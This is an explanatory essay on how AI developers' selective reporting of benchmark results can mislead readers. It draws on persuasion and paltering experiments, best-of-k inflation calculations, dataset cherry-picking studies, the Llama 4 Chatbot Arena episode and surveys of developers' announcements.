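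If the same is true of test results, a developer that publishes only the five coding tests that Model A won could sway readers about as much as one that invents five wins. But the experiment measured opinions, which can change without a factual mistake. A negative article may make someone like its subject less without misleading them about the facts, whereas a reader who concludes from the five wins that Model A has proved better than Model B is mistaken. A finding of no difference also needs a margin of error, because a sample can be too small to detect a real difference, just as 500 questions are too few to show which of Models A and B is better.

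Another set of experiments seems to go further and show that the truth persuades better than lies. *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,607 participants. Writers tried to persuade people of a claim in two of the experiments and to attract as much attention as possible in the other two. People wrote the messages in one experiment of each pair, and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote them in the other (Setionago, 2026, *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*). Some writers had to use information they believed to be true, some had to use information they believed to be false, and the rest could write what they liked. A separate group then rated the messages.

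Readers found the messages that were meant to be true more persuasive and were more willing to share them. The false messages often reduced readers' belief in the claim. Writers who were free to say anything mostly told the truth.

Allen and colleagues found lies about as effective as selected facts, while Fay and colleagues found them less effective than the truth. The most likely explanation for this apparent conflict is that the lies were not equally easy to spot. In the experiments by Fay and colleagues, a message's persuasiveness depended mainly on how true it seemed, so a lie that readers recognised would have failed. The fabrications used by Allen and colleagues may have been harder to recognise because they appeared in full articles and were written by a newer language model.

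The results are also compatible because "true" in these experiments doesn't mean complete. Someone told to argue for a claim using true information will naturally pick the facts that support it. Fay and colleagues compared true messages with false ones, not complete accounts with partial ones. The advantage they found for truth may therefore extend to half-truths, such as an accurate report that includes only a developer's favorable results.

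How much a lie weakens its author's case depends on what readers already know. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* reports an experiment with 40,968 ratings of statements about climate change. Participants rated false statements about 1.2 points lower than true ones on agreement and about 0.9 points lower on persuasiveness. Adding a persuasion technique lowered agreement with true statements by about 0.15 points and barely changed agreement with false ones.

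Most people have heard a good deal about climate change, so they can check statements about it against what they know. Without such knowledge, people favor true statements over false ones by a much smaller margin. In *Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025), 100 students each recorded two 30-second videos, one describing a real news story and one describing a story they had made up. Online viewers, who earned money for guessing correctly, believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones. Someone reading a developer's private test results is more like these viewers than like the people rating climate statements.

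### Why people who want to mislead might prefer true statements

One reason people use selected facts, even if lies work about as well, is that they overestimate how often others will believe the truth. The students in the video experiment expected viewers to believe 67% of their true videos, 11 points more than viewers did. Their guess for the false videos, 51%, was almost exactly right.

Gneezy and Serra-Garcia then let 276 other students choose which kind of video to record, and offered some of them twice as much money for a false one. When the payment didn't depend on convincing anybody, 81% chose to lie, compared with 33% when they had to convince a viewer to get paid. Needing to persuade someone made these students more truthful, at least in the sense that fewer of them made things up.

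A second reason is that true statements feel more honest. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start. A buyer asks whether the car has ever had problems. Half the participants could either admit the problems or lie and say there had been none. The other half could either admit them or palter, by saying that the car drives smoothly and started without trouble in freezing weather the week before. Telling the truth gave a 30% chance of a one-dollar bonus, paltering 60% and lying 80%. Even so, 71% of those who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie. Participants rated the palter as much more ethical than the lie.

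These results suggest that a developer under pressure to impress is more likely to leave out bad scores than to fake good ones. Faking a score is also riskier, since outsiders can often rerun a public benchmark.

People may also select facts without trying to mislead anyone. Ndiaye (2026) let 1,200 US adults decide whether to pass on accurate immigration statistics to people who had the numbers wrong. Participants shared the statistics more than 80% of the time, but were about eight points more likely to share one that suited their own politics. A bias of this size does little harm when people share almost everything. At roughly these rates, someone with ten favourable facts and ten unfavourable ones would share about nine of the favourable and eight of the unfavourable. But if a developer has room to report only three of ten results, a slight preference for good news could decide which ones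 readers see.

### How palters work and how people judge them

Rogers and colleagues also tested paltering in face-to-face negotiations. In the experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a plot of land that was worth far more for commercial development than for housing. The buyer, who worked for the researchers, planned a commercial development. When asked about these plans, the buyer told the truth, lied or paltered. The palter began, "We have only ever developed residential property before." After the negotiation, the researchers told each seller what the buyer had really planned.

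| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Lowest price sellers would accept, on average | Buyer's honesty out of 7, rated once sellers knew the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter misled sellers almost as well as the lie, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. Sellers trusted the paltering buyer as much as the honest one until they learned the truth.

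However, the sellers knew that the buyer ran a residential development firm, so they had reason to expect housing before anyone spoke. The experiment also had no group in which the buyer dodged the question or said nothing, so it can't show how much of the false belief came from the palter and how much the sellers would have held anyway. Similarly, when readers of an AI report already expect a new model to beat the old ones, a one-sided table may confirm that belief rather than create it.

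People who palter, or mislead others with true statements, judge their own behavior less harshly than the people they mislead do. In one online experiment, 258 participants imagined either paltering to sell a faulty car or buying the car and later learning they had been misled. Sellers rated their own ethics at 3.4 out of 7, and buyers rated the seller's at 2.5. The gap was wider in 98 online negotiations over land, in which the researchers told some buyers to palter and others to be honest. The buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers they dealt with rated it at 2.8. A fifth of the buyers told to be honest also paltered.

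The staff who choose the results for a release announcement may feel they have been honest because every number is correct. But an outsider can infer little from their sincerity about whether readers will feel misled when they learn that some tests were left out.

Paltering didn't clearly increase buyers' overall profit in the online negotiations. Buyers told to palter made 16% more profit than buyers told to be honest when they reached a deal, but 15% of their negotiations failed, compared with 2% for the honest group. When failed negotiations were included, the two groups earned about the same.

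In a further experiment with 255 people, participants judged their own palter more harshly if the buyer had asked about the engine (2.7 out of 7) than if the buyer had only mentioned it (3.4). By that standard, a developer that publishes a selective table unprompted is less at fault than one that gives the same table to a customer who asked for all the results.

Francesca Gino co-wrote this research with four others. A Harvard investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49*, a web page where her four co-authors state who handled the data, three say that Gino helped collect the data for only one study, a pilot. The fourth, Richard Zeckhauser, doesn't know. In that pilot study, which produced none of the results above, 52% of 184 executives said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21%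 said they lied outright. Those figures deserve some caution, although Todd Rogers has posted the data for others to check.

### What people make of silence

According to the disclosure argument, sellers will reveal everything if buyers treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this with a game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player, the sender, sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and can either show it to a second player, the receiver, or stay silent, but can't lie. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a high one.

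Under full disclosure, senders in this game would reveal every number except perhaps a 1. But if receivers guess 3, the average of all five numbers, whenever a sender reveals nothing, a sender with a 2 gains a point by hiding it. If senders hide every 1 and 2 and reveal the rest, receivers' guesses about the hidden numbers are too high by 1.5 points on average.

In the game, senders showed good numbers and withheld bad ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when a number was withheld. Senders predicted receivers' guesses fairly accurately, so they were right to think that hiding a bad number would benefit them.

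Receivers trusted too much mainly when they didn't get repeated feedback. Readers of AI reports seldom get any, because nobody tells them afterwards what a missing score was. A company that buys models every few months and tests them itself can more easily learn which developers leave out scores because they are bad.

The receivers also knew that the sender had seen a number, whereas readers of a release announcement often don't know whether the developer ran a certain test. The receivers' mistakes therefore show that people can be too trusting even when the sender is obviously withholding information, but they don't show how suspicious a reader should be of a missing benchmark.

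### Whether expertise protects readers

People who use AI reports at work may be harder to mislead than students or Facebook users. Doctors are a useful comparison because they are trained to read evidence and often see only the summary of a study. Isabelle Boutron and colleagues tested them in a randomised trial published in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* in 2014.

Boutron and colleagues took published abstracts of cancer trials that presented the treatment favourably even though the main result was not statistically significant, a practice researchers call spin. They rewrote each abstract without the spin, then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one version or the other. Clinicians who read the original rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be very small or fairly large.

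The clinicians who read the original abstracts also rated the trials as less rigorous, so some of them may have noticed a problem. As a group, they still had a better opinion of the treatment. They were also more interested in reading the full article, where they might have found the evidence to correct that opinion.

This trial is the closest of the experiments to the case of Models A and B, because it showed professionals a result that could be due to chance and presented it as a success. It suggests that expertise doesn't fully protect readers, although rating something on a scale is not the same as deciding how to treat a patient. The spin in these abstracts was also mostly in the wording and emphasis, but a benchmark table has hardly any wording, so it can mislead readers only through which numbers it includes.

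### A direct test with a benchmark table

An experiment on AI reports could use the example from the theory of disclosure in which Model A's developer runs ten tests and has room to publish three. Researchers would tell all participants the odds that the example assumes. They would then randomly assign people to one of four versions of the announcement:

1. A table of three tests, all won by Model A.
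2. The same table, with a sentence saying that the developer chose the three tests before seeing any results.
3. The same table, with a sentence saying that the developer ran ten tests and picked three that Model A won.
4. The results of all ten tests.

Participants would say how likely it is that Model A is better. The right answer is about 80% for the second version and 51% for the third. The first group's answers would show which of these situations people assume when the developer tells them nothing. If the first group answers close to 80%, the bare table misleads people whenever the developer picked the tests afterwards. If the third group also answers close to 80%, people don't know how to use the sentence, and disclosing the selection wouldn't help them much.

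The same design could test margins of error. One group would see that Model A scored 82% and Model B 80%, and another would also see that the interval around the difference runs from −3 to +7 percentage points. Suppose 70% of the first group conclude that the tests show Model A is better. Researchers would need about 90 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 50% in the second group, or about 350 per group for a drop to 60%.

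A third comparison could put the interval in a linked system card instead of below the table, and record how many people open it. That would show whether the Facebook finding about headlines applies here. Researchers should recruit procurement staff and journalists as well as the general public, since a table that misleads casual readers may not affect a company's choice of model. They should also pay for accurate answers, as Gneezy and Serra-Garcia did, because someone skimming a table for a survey has little reason to think about what might be missing.

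## How far selection alone can move a benchmark result

How badly a selective table misleads depends partly on how far the published results differ from the full set. Few readers would need to worry if omissions moved scores by a tenth of a point. Probability theory gives the size of the effect when a developer publishes the best of several scores on one test. By re-analysing existing results, researchers have measured the effect of publishing results from only some tests.

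### The best of several noisy scores

Suppose Model A's developer trains ten equally good variants, tests each one and publishes the highest score. Suppose also that chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a little less than the standard error worked out earlier for a 500-question test.

The published score will usually be too high. To see by how much, consider the chance that all ten scores fall below a certain level. If each score independently has a chance F of doing so, the chance for all ten is F¹⁰, which is 50% when F is 93.3%. On a normal bell curve, 93.3% of scores lie below the point 1.5 standard deviations above the centre. So half the time, the best of ten is at least 1.5s too high. The average is slightly more, 1.54s, because the top score is occasionally very lucky. For any number of variants k, the average comes from this formula,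 where φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ is the share of it below x:

average excess = s × ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k − 1) dx

| Variants tested (k) | Average excess | With s = 1.5 points, independent errors | With s = 1.5 points, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16s | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1.54s | 2.3 points | 1.6 points |
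| 20 | 1.87s | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25s | 3.4 points | 2.4 points |

Going from one variant to ten inflates the reported score by 2.3 points, and going from ten to 50 adds only about one more. Suppose Model A's developer reports the best of ten variants, while Model B is as good as each of those variants but was tested once. Model A will lead by 2.3 points on average, and it will come out ahead ten times out of eleven, since each of the eleven scores is equally likely to be the highest. Selection alone could easily have produced the two-point lead in the release announcement.

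The last column of the table is more realistic, because a developer normally gives every variant the same questions. As in the paired comparison of Models A and B, luck with the questions moves all the scores together, so only the part of the error that differs between variants can raise the best score above the others. If the errors have correlation r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 2.3 points to 1.6. If Model B's errors are equally correlated with the variants' errors, Model A still wins ten times out of eleven, but by a smaller margin.

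Real variants usually differ in ability, so picking the highest score also tends to pick a better model. Suppose the variants' true abilities have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same as the noise in their scores, and the errors are independent. The highest scorer of ten will score about 3.3 points above the average variant. About half of that gap is real and half is luck. The developer can remove the luck by testing the winner again on new questions and publishing the second score.

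### Choosing which tests to publish

Choosing which tests to report can change a result more than choosing which runs to report, because models differ in what they are good at. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of choosing datasets when evaluating methods that predict future values, such as sales or traffic, from past ones. They compared 13 methods on 13 standard datasets and calculated how each method would rank if a researcher reported only some of the datasets.

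By choosing four datasets, reportedly the number most studies use, a researcher could make six of the 13 methods (46%) look like the best and ten (77%) rank in the top three. With three datasets, seven methods could come first and twelve could make the top three. Even with six datasets, ten could make the top three. There are 715 ways to pick four datasets from 13, so a researcher has many chances to find a set that favors a particular method.

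Some methods needed favorable dataset selection more than others. TCN, a neural network, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet a researcher could present it as the best method by choosing which six datasets to report. ETS, a classical method, shared the best median rank, and its rank varied much less. Roque and colleagues also found that testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

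These figures describe what a researcher with the full results could do, and they don't show that anyone did it. The paper also uses "cherry-picking" for random choices of a few unrepresentative datasets, which would not count here unless the choice favoured one side. But a random choice can still produce a false winner, so testing on only a few datasets is a problem even when everyone is honest.

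*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper about a widely used collection of datasets, gives an extreme example of selection. It describes a method that discards the first quarter of every data series before comparing them. This is a bad idea, as results on the whole collection confirm, but the method beat the standard approach on all 20 datasets that the paper's authors picked.

### Why more tests don't solve the problem, and what might

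Komiyama and Maehara (2018) showed in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* that asking developers to publish more tests can backfire if the number of available tests also grows. They imagined a reporter who knows how a new method did on every available dataset and publishes only the best results.

Suppose the new method is no better than the old one, and the reporter needs one result significant at the 5% level. The chance of a false success is 5% with one dataset, but rises to 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) with 20 to choose from.

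Suppose the reporter must average several results but can still leave out two-thirds of them. Measured in standard deviations of the differences between datasets, the best three of nine results will average about 1.0, and an average of three must exceed 0.95 to be significant. The best ten of 30 will average about 1.1, but an average of ten only needs to exceed 0.52. The threshold is lower for a larger sample because the significance test assumes that luck averages out, which it doesn't when the reporter keeps only the lucky results.

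One correction is to compare the published average with the average that the best ten of 30 results would have by chance. Komiyama and Maehara see two drawbacks. Readers must know that there were 30 results, which a selective report leaves out. The correction also assumes every reporter cherry-picks, so an honest one can't get credit for a modest improvement.

They prefer to have an inspector test the two methods on other datasets, chosen at random. The inspector then checks whether the published improvement is suspiciously larger than the new one:

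Z = (published average − inspector's average) / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of published and inspected datasets, and the averages are again in standard deviations. If each side uses five datasets, the inspector flags the result at the 5% level when the published average exceeds the inspected average by more than 1.04. Smaller exaggerations go undetected, so the proposal also requires the reporter to show a minimum improvement larger than zero.

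Komiyama and Maehara tested selective reporting on 66 real datasets with two standard classification methods, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees. The trees performed better on average. A reporter who published only the five datasets that most favoured logistic regression could claim the opposite with a p-value of 0.0026, which would normally count as strong evidence. An inspector who drew five datasets at random detected the bias in 959 of 1,000 trials.

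That success rate applies to an extreme case, the best five results out of 66. A developer that drops two bad results out of ten would be much harder to catch. The inspector also needs a suitable list to draw from. If Model A's developer claims only that it is good at coding, comparing its coding scores with random scores from law and medicine would raise a false alarm. But a large customer could run a similar check by testing Models A and B on five coding benchmarks drawn from a public list. This would show whether Model A's lead holds on tests that its developer didn't pick, though not how many variants the developer had tried.

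### How many leads depend on a few tests

A complete table can also mislead if readers take the highest average to mean that a model is better across the board. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, checked how often the model with the better average also had the other qualities that readers might expect of a winner. For each pair of models, Oh calculated the leader's advantage on every task, δ, and applied three checks:

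- **Effect size:** mean of δ / standard deviation of δ. The lead must be more than 0.2 times as large as its variation from task to task.
- **Win rate:** number of tasks with δ > 0 / number of tasks. The leader must win more than 60% of tasks.
- **Breakdown point:** smallest number of tasks whose removal ends the lead / number of tasks. It must take the removal of more than 20% of tasks to do so.

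A comparison is "fragile" if it fails any check, and the fragility rate is the share of pairs that are fragile. Suppose Model A beats Model B by four points on each of four tests and loses by one point on each of six. Its average lead is one point. The effect size is 0.39, and ending the lead would require removing three of the ten tests, so the comparison passes two checks. It is still fragile because Model A wins only 40% of the tests.

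The breakdown point is the most relevant check here because it measures how much selective omission a result can withstand. If a comparison fails this check, leaving out a fifth of the tasks or fewer could eliminate or reverse the lead.

Oh compared up to 20 top models on each of ten benchmarks, using results published by the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Fail effect size | Fail win rate | Fail breakdown point | Fail at least one |
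|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (general knowledge) | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% |
| LiveBench (mixed language tasks) | 22% | 39% | 36% | 44% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 30% | 35% | 32% | 46% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 26% | 21% | 41% | 42% |
| VBench (video generation) | 22% | 34% | 47% | 54% |
| TabArena, two-way classification | 28% | 38% | 59% | 61% |
| TabArena, multi-way classification | 44% | 42% | 52% | 59% |
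| TabArena, predicting numbers | 3% | 47% | 55% | 58% |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting), absolute error | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting), squared error | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% |

Of the 1,702 pairs, 52% were fragile, which supports Oh's headline claim that more than half of top-model comparisons fail somewhere. But the ten benchmarks come from seven leaderboards, because Oh splits TabArena into three and scores TSFM-Bench twice. Those two leaderboards have the highest rates of fragile pairs and don't test chatbots. Without them, 45% of pairs are fragile, and on the three benchmarks of language and vision-language models, 42% are.

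The overall fragility rate of 52% depends little on combining the three checks or on the exact win rate required. Failing a pair for missing any one check is a strict standard, and three unrelated checks that each failed a quarter of pairs would together fail 58%. But the failures overlap heavily. On HELM MMLU, the three checks together flagged 39% of pairs, compared with the 67% expected if they were unrelated, and only four points more than the breakdown point flagged alone. Across all ten benchmarks, the breakdown point alone fails 47% of pairs. Oh also tried lowering the required win rate from 60% to 50%, which reduced the overall fragility rate only to 49%. Oh goes too far in writing that the rates on all ten benchmarks stay above 50% even with lenient thresholds, since four of them are below 50% with the standard ones.

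A more serious problem is that the checks don't measure whether a lead could be due to chance. On the speech benchmark, only 9% of model pairs differed significantly on a standard statistical test, yet 54% passed all three checks. Because the benchmark has only eight datasets, a lead can pass the effect-size check while being just 0.57 standard errors above zero. On HELM MMLU, by contrast, at least 14% of pairs differed significantly and were still fragile. A model can be reliably better on average because it is much better at a few things, which may be what a buyer wants.

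Oh argues that adding tasks doesn't reduce fragility, since the fragility rate on HELM MMLU was 30% with seven subjects and 39% with all 57. The checks partly explain this. More tasks shrink the margin of error around an average lead, but they don't change how much the lead varies from task to task or what share of tasks the leader tends to win.

On HELM MMLU, 53% of comparisons among the top ten models were fragile, compared with 20% among the top 60. This is the most useful finding for readers of release announcements, because developers mostly boast about beating their closest rivals, and those are the comparisons that omitting a few tests can most easily change.

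### Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

The best-documented case of a developer testing many variants before a release comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings using the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that best fit the votes. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time.

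In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena rating of 1417, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Users then discovered that the model on the leaderboard was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one they could download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* notes that Meta had openly labelled it experimental, but many users assumed its second place reflected the public release.

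LMArena, which ran the site, said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the released version to the leaderboard. That version came 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. AINews reports that the released version lost to several older models, including GPT-4o, and that Meta said it often tries out multiple variants.

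A fall from second to 32nd is too large to attribute to chance variation in votes. Voters preferred the experimental version, so its rating was accurate, but readers could mistake it for the public release's rating. Careful readers could find a clue in Meta's label, but the omission still meets the conditions for cherry-picking set out earlier. Meta knew that the two versions differed, the difference changed what a reasonable reader would conclude, and leaving it unclear made the public release look better.

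Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported the extent of private testing in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They collected contests from January to March 2025 and traced the anonymous models to their makers. Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on a leaderboard for vision models. Google had tested ten on the main leaderboard. Academic laboratories had tested none. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

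As an experiment, they also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Publishing only the higher rating would have moved the model up several places in each case, and for the identical copies the gain would have been pure luck.

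### How much private testing inflated the ratings

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of these findings. It correctly attributes the gap between the two identical copies to ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. Best-of-k reporting inflates scores by selecting for favorable noise of this kind. The intervals extended about 21 points to either side, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. Publishing the better of two identical copies would therefore inflate a rating by about six points on average.

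The larger disagreement is about how much testing many variants raises the best rating. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but reported its result inconsistently. In a summary, they write that testing ten variants raises the best rating by about 100 points, but in the main text they write that testing 20 raises it by about 50. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily. In its own simulation, LMArena found an increase of only about 11 points after 50 tests of 3,000 votes each.

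If each vote between equally good models is like a coin toss, 3,000 votes give a rating with a standard deviation of about six points. By the best-of-k formula, the best of 50 such ratings would be about 14 points too high, close to LMArena's figure. A 100-point gain from the best of ten would require a standard deviation of 65 points, far more than noise could produce, so most of that gain would have to come from real differences between the variants.

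LMArena's operators see nothing wrong with such gains. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, they argue that helping developers choose their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. This is reasonable if the developer releases the chosen model and readers understand that the rating measures what voters like. It is less reasonable if readers treat the rating as a measure of general ability, since the most popular of 27 variants may be the one with the most charming style.

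Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how much either effect contributed to Maverick's rating. Singh and colleagues could count the private variants but couldn't see their final scores.

LMArena also argues that any inflation fades as new users vote on the released model. If the site pools old and new votes, the inflation is proportional to the old votes' share of the total. An 11-point excess from 3,000 votes would shrink to about 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes and to about one point after 27,000. But developers and journalists tend to quote the rating on release day, when it is most inflated.

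The two sides also disagreed about whether the policy was secret. The site's March 2024 policy described the testing of unreleased models, so LMArena could fairly say that private testing was public knowledge. However, LMArena promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants, and the later *Chatbot Arena Policy* does so. LMArena said that every developer had the same access and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never tested privately before their experiment.

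In its first public response, LMArena said it prevents developers from simply reporting their highest score, because it publishes a rating only for the model they release. Willison objected that a developer can still test dozens of variants, release the one with the highest rating and leave the other ratings unpublished.

### What the leaderboard has changed

The site, now called Arena, has adopted some of the critics' suggestions. Its policy dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gives a model that its developer tested anonymously a "preliminary" rating until enough people have voted on the public version. In 2025 LMArena had promised such a label only for developers that tested more than ten variants in parallel. Developers that want a rating published shortly before a model's release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical.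 Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the versions turn out to differ, as they did with Maverick. The site also keeps a public list of models that it has retired from voting.

Singh and colleagues had mainly asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. The 2026 policy does neither. Arena still gives the results of private tests only to the developer and then removes the model, and the policy doesn't require anyone to disclose how many variants were tested. A reader who sees a preliminary rating knows the developer tested the model privately, but can't tell whether it was the only candidate or the best of 27.

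Arena also has more reason than before to keep developers happy. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reports that its paid evaluation service had reached annualised revenue of $100 million by June. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), reports that the customers include AI developers and that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October. This doesn't show that Arena favours its customers, but publishing all their failed variants would now embarrass companies that pay it.

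### A search for inflated scores that found little

If developers often trained for certain benchmarks or reported scores selectively, their models should look better on the benchmarks they publish than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and found no statistically significant difference. Most of them worked at the research group Epoch AI. The other two worked at Google DeepMind, which funded the work and whose models were among those analysed.

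Their method puts models and benchmarks on one scale, even when different models have taken different tests. It assumes that each score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ( α × (C − D) )

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. On this scale, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

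Ho and colleagues then divided benchmarks from 2024 or later into nine on which at least one of eight major developers had publicly reported a score and ten on which none had. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group and compared the two estimates. Separate estimates have no common zero point, so the researchers placed one benchmark, the anchor, in both groups and repeated the analysis with a different anchor each time. They count 20 anchors, although the two groups contain 19 benchmarks.

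On average, models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two to three months of progress. To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each anchor and measured the gap between the groups. Random splits often produced gaps as large as the real one. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, all above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 20 results are not independent, because they reuse nearly the same scores.

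This is the best evidence against widespread inflation, but it bears more on training for benchmarks than on selective reporting. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself, under consistent conditions, and gathered the other scores from outside sources. When Epoch AI runs a test, the developer cannot hide a bad result or publish the best of ten runs, so those scores could be used to detect that a developer had trained its model for the benchmark, but not that it had reported its own results selectively.

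Comparing the two groups also misses selection that differs between developers. Suppose Model A's developer reports only coding tests, where Model A is strong, and Model B's developer reports only reasoning tests, where Model B is strong. All these tests count as reported for both models. Each model does better on its own developer's tests and worse on its rival's, so the average across models may show no effect of selection, even though both developers published one-sided tables.

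The test could also miss a fairly large effect. If the gaps from random splits follow a bell curve, the average p-value implies that the true gap would have to be roughly 0.3 to 0.4 units for the test to detect it 80% of the time. That is six to eight months of progress, or seven to ten percentage points on a benchmark with α = 1 and scores near 50%. Publishing the best of ten equally good variants adds about 2.3 points, or 0.09 units, which the test would almost certainly have missed.

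## Surveys of what AI developers report

The search for inflated scores pooled the benchmarks of eight developers, so it couldn't show which tests each developer picks for its own models. Several groups of researchers have studied those choices by reading what developers publish. Their surveys can show that developers use different tests or leave out the settings they used, but not how many results a developer obtained and never published.

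### Which benchmarks developers choose

Baack and colleagues recorded every benchmark in the main announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. Twenty-seven releases mentioned no benchmark.

Someone comparing two new models often has few shared benchmark results to use. The most common benchmark was AIME 2025, a set of mathematics competition problems, which appeared in 46.8% of announcements. If developers chose benchmarks independently, two randomly picked announcements would both include it only about 22% of the time (0.468²).

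| Benchmark | Share of announcements that include it | Chance that two random announcements both do |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (most common) | 46.8% | 22% |
| MMMLU (tenth) | 24.5% | 6% |
| HMMT 2025 (fifteenth) | 16.0% | 3% |

The real chances are probably higher, since rival models of the same kind are usually tested on the same benchmarks. But Baack and colleagues usually counted variants of a benchmark as one, even if developers had scored them differently, so two announcements can report the same benchmark without having comparable scores.

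Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it as one. DeepSeek and Mistral sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader who compares the "reasoning" rows of two tables may be comparing different skills.

These figures show that developers choose which test results to include in their announcements, and that their choices make models hard to compare. They don't show that anyone hid a bad result. If Model A's announcement includes a coding test that Model B's omits, readers can't tell from the announcements whether Model B scored lower, scored higher but its developer had no room for the result, or was never tested.

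There are also innocent reasons why so many benchmarks have only one user. More than a quarter of the benchmarks (28.1%) came out in 2025, so other developers had little time to adopt them. The dataset covers image, audio and video models as well as chatbots, and these need different tests. In 36 cases, a developer had written all or part of a benchmark that it used on its own models. A developer may write a test because existing ones don't measure what it has been working on, though such a test is also likely to suit its model.

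Researchers could use the dataset to look for withheld results. They would list the benchmarks that a developer reported for one model but not for the next, then check outside scores to see whether the new model had fallen behind its rivals on them. If developers dropped benchmarks much more often when their models trailed than when they led, that would be good evidence of selective reporting. Researchers would need to treat saturated benchmarks separately.

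None of the 231 benchmarks tests for bias, harmful behaviour or security flaws. But Baack and colleagues read only announcements, and developers usually put such results in system cards.

### How often test settings are missing

Even when two developers report the same benchmark, a reader needs to know how each ran it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitoring tool that gathers published results from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers. It covers 101,843 results from 30 organisations, across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

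For each combination of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the tool checks for settings needed to repeat the test. These include temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary between runs, and the maximum length of an answer. Of 50,461 combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one required setting. Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, also require a plan and limits for the evaluation, and none of the records included these.

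The researchers then looked at 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outside tester had reported results. On average, the outside testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' records contained none.

The database may omit settings that developers did report, which could explain some of the apparent gap in disclosure between developers and outsiders. If a developer gave the temperature in a footnote to its system card and nobody entered it, the tool counts it as absent. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their main source is a community collection that is still growing and incomplete. Checking the 180 pairs against the developers' own documents would show how much of the gap comes from missing entries.

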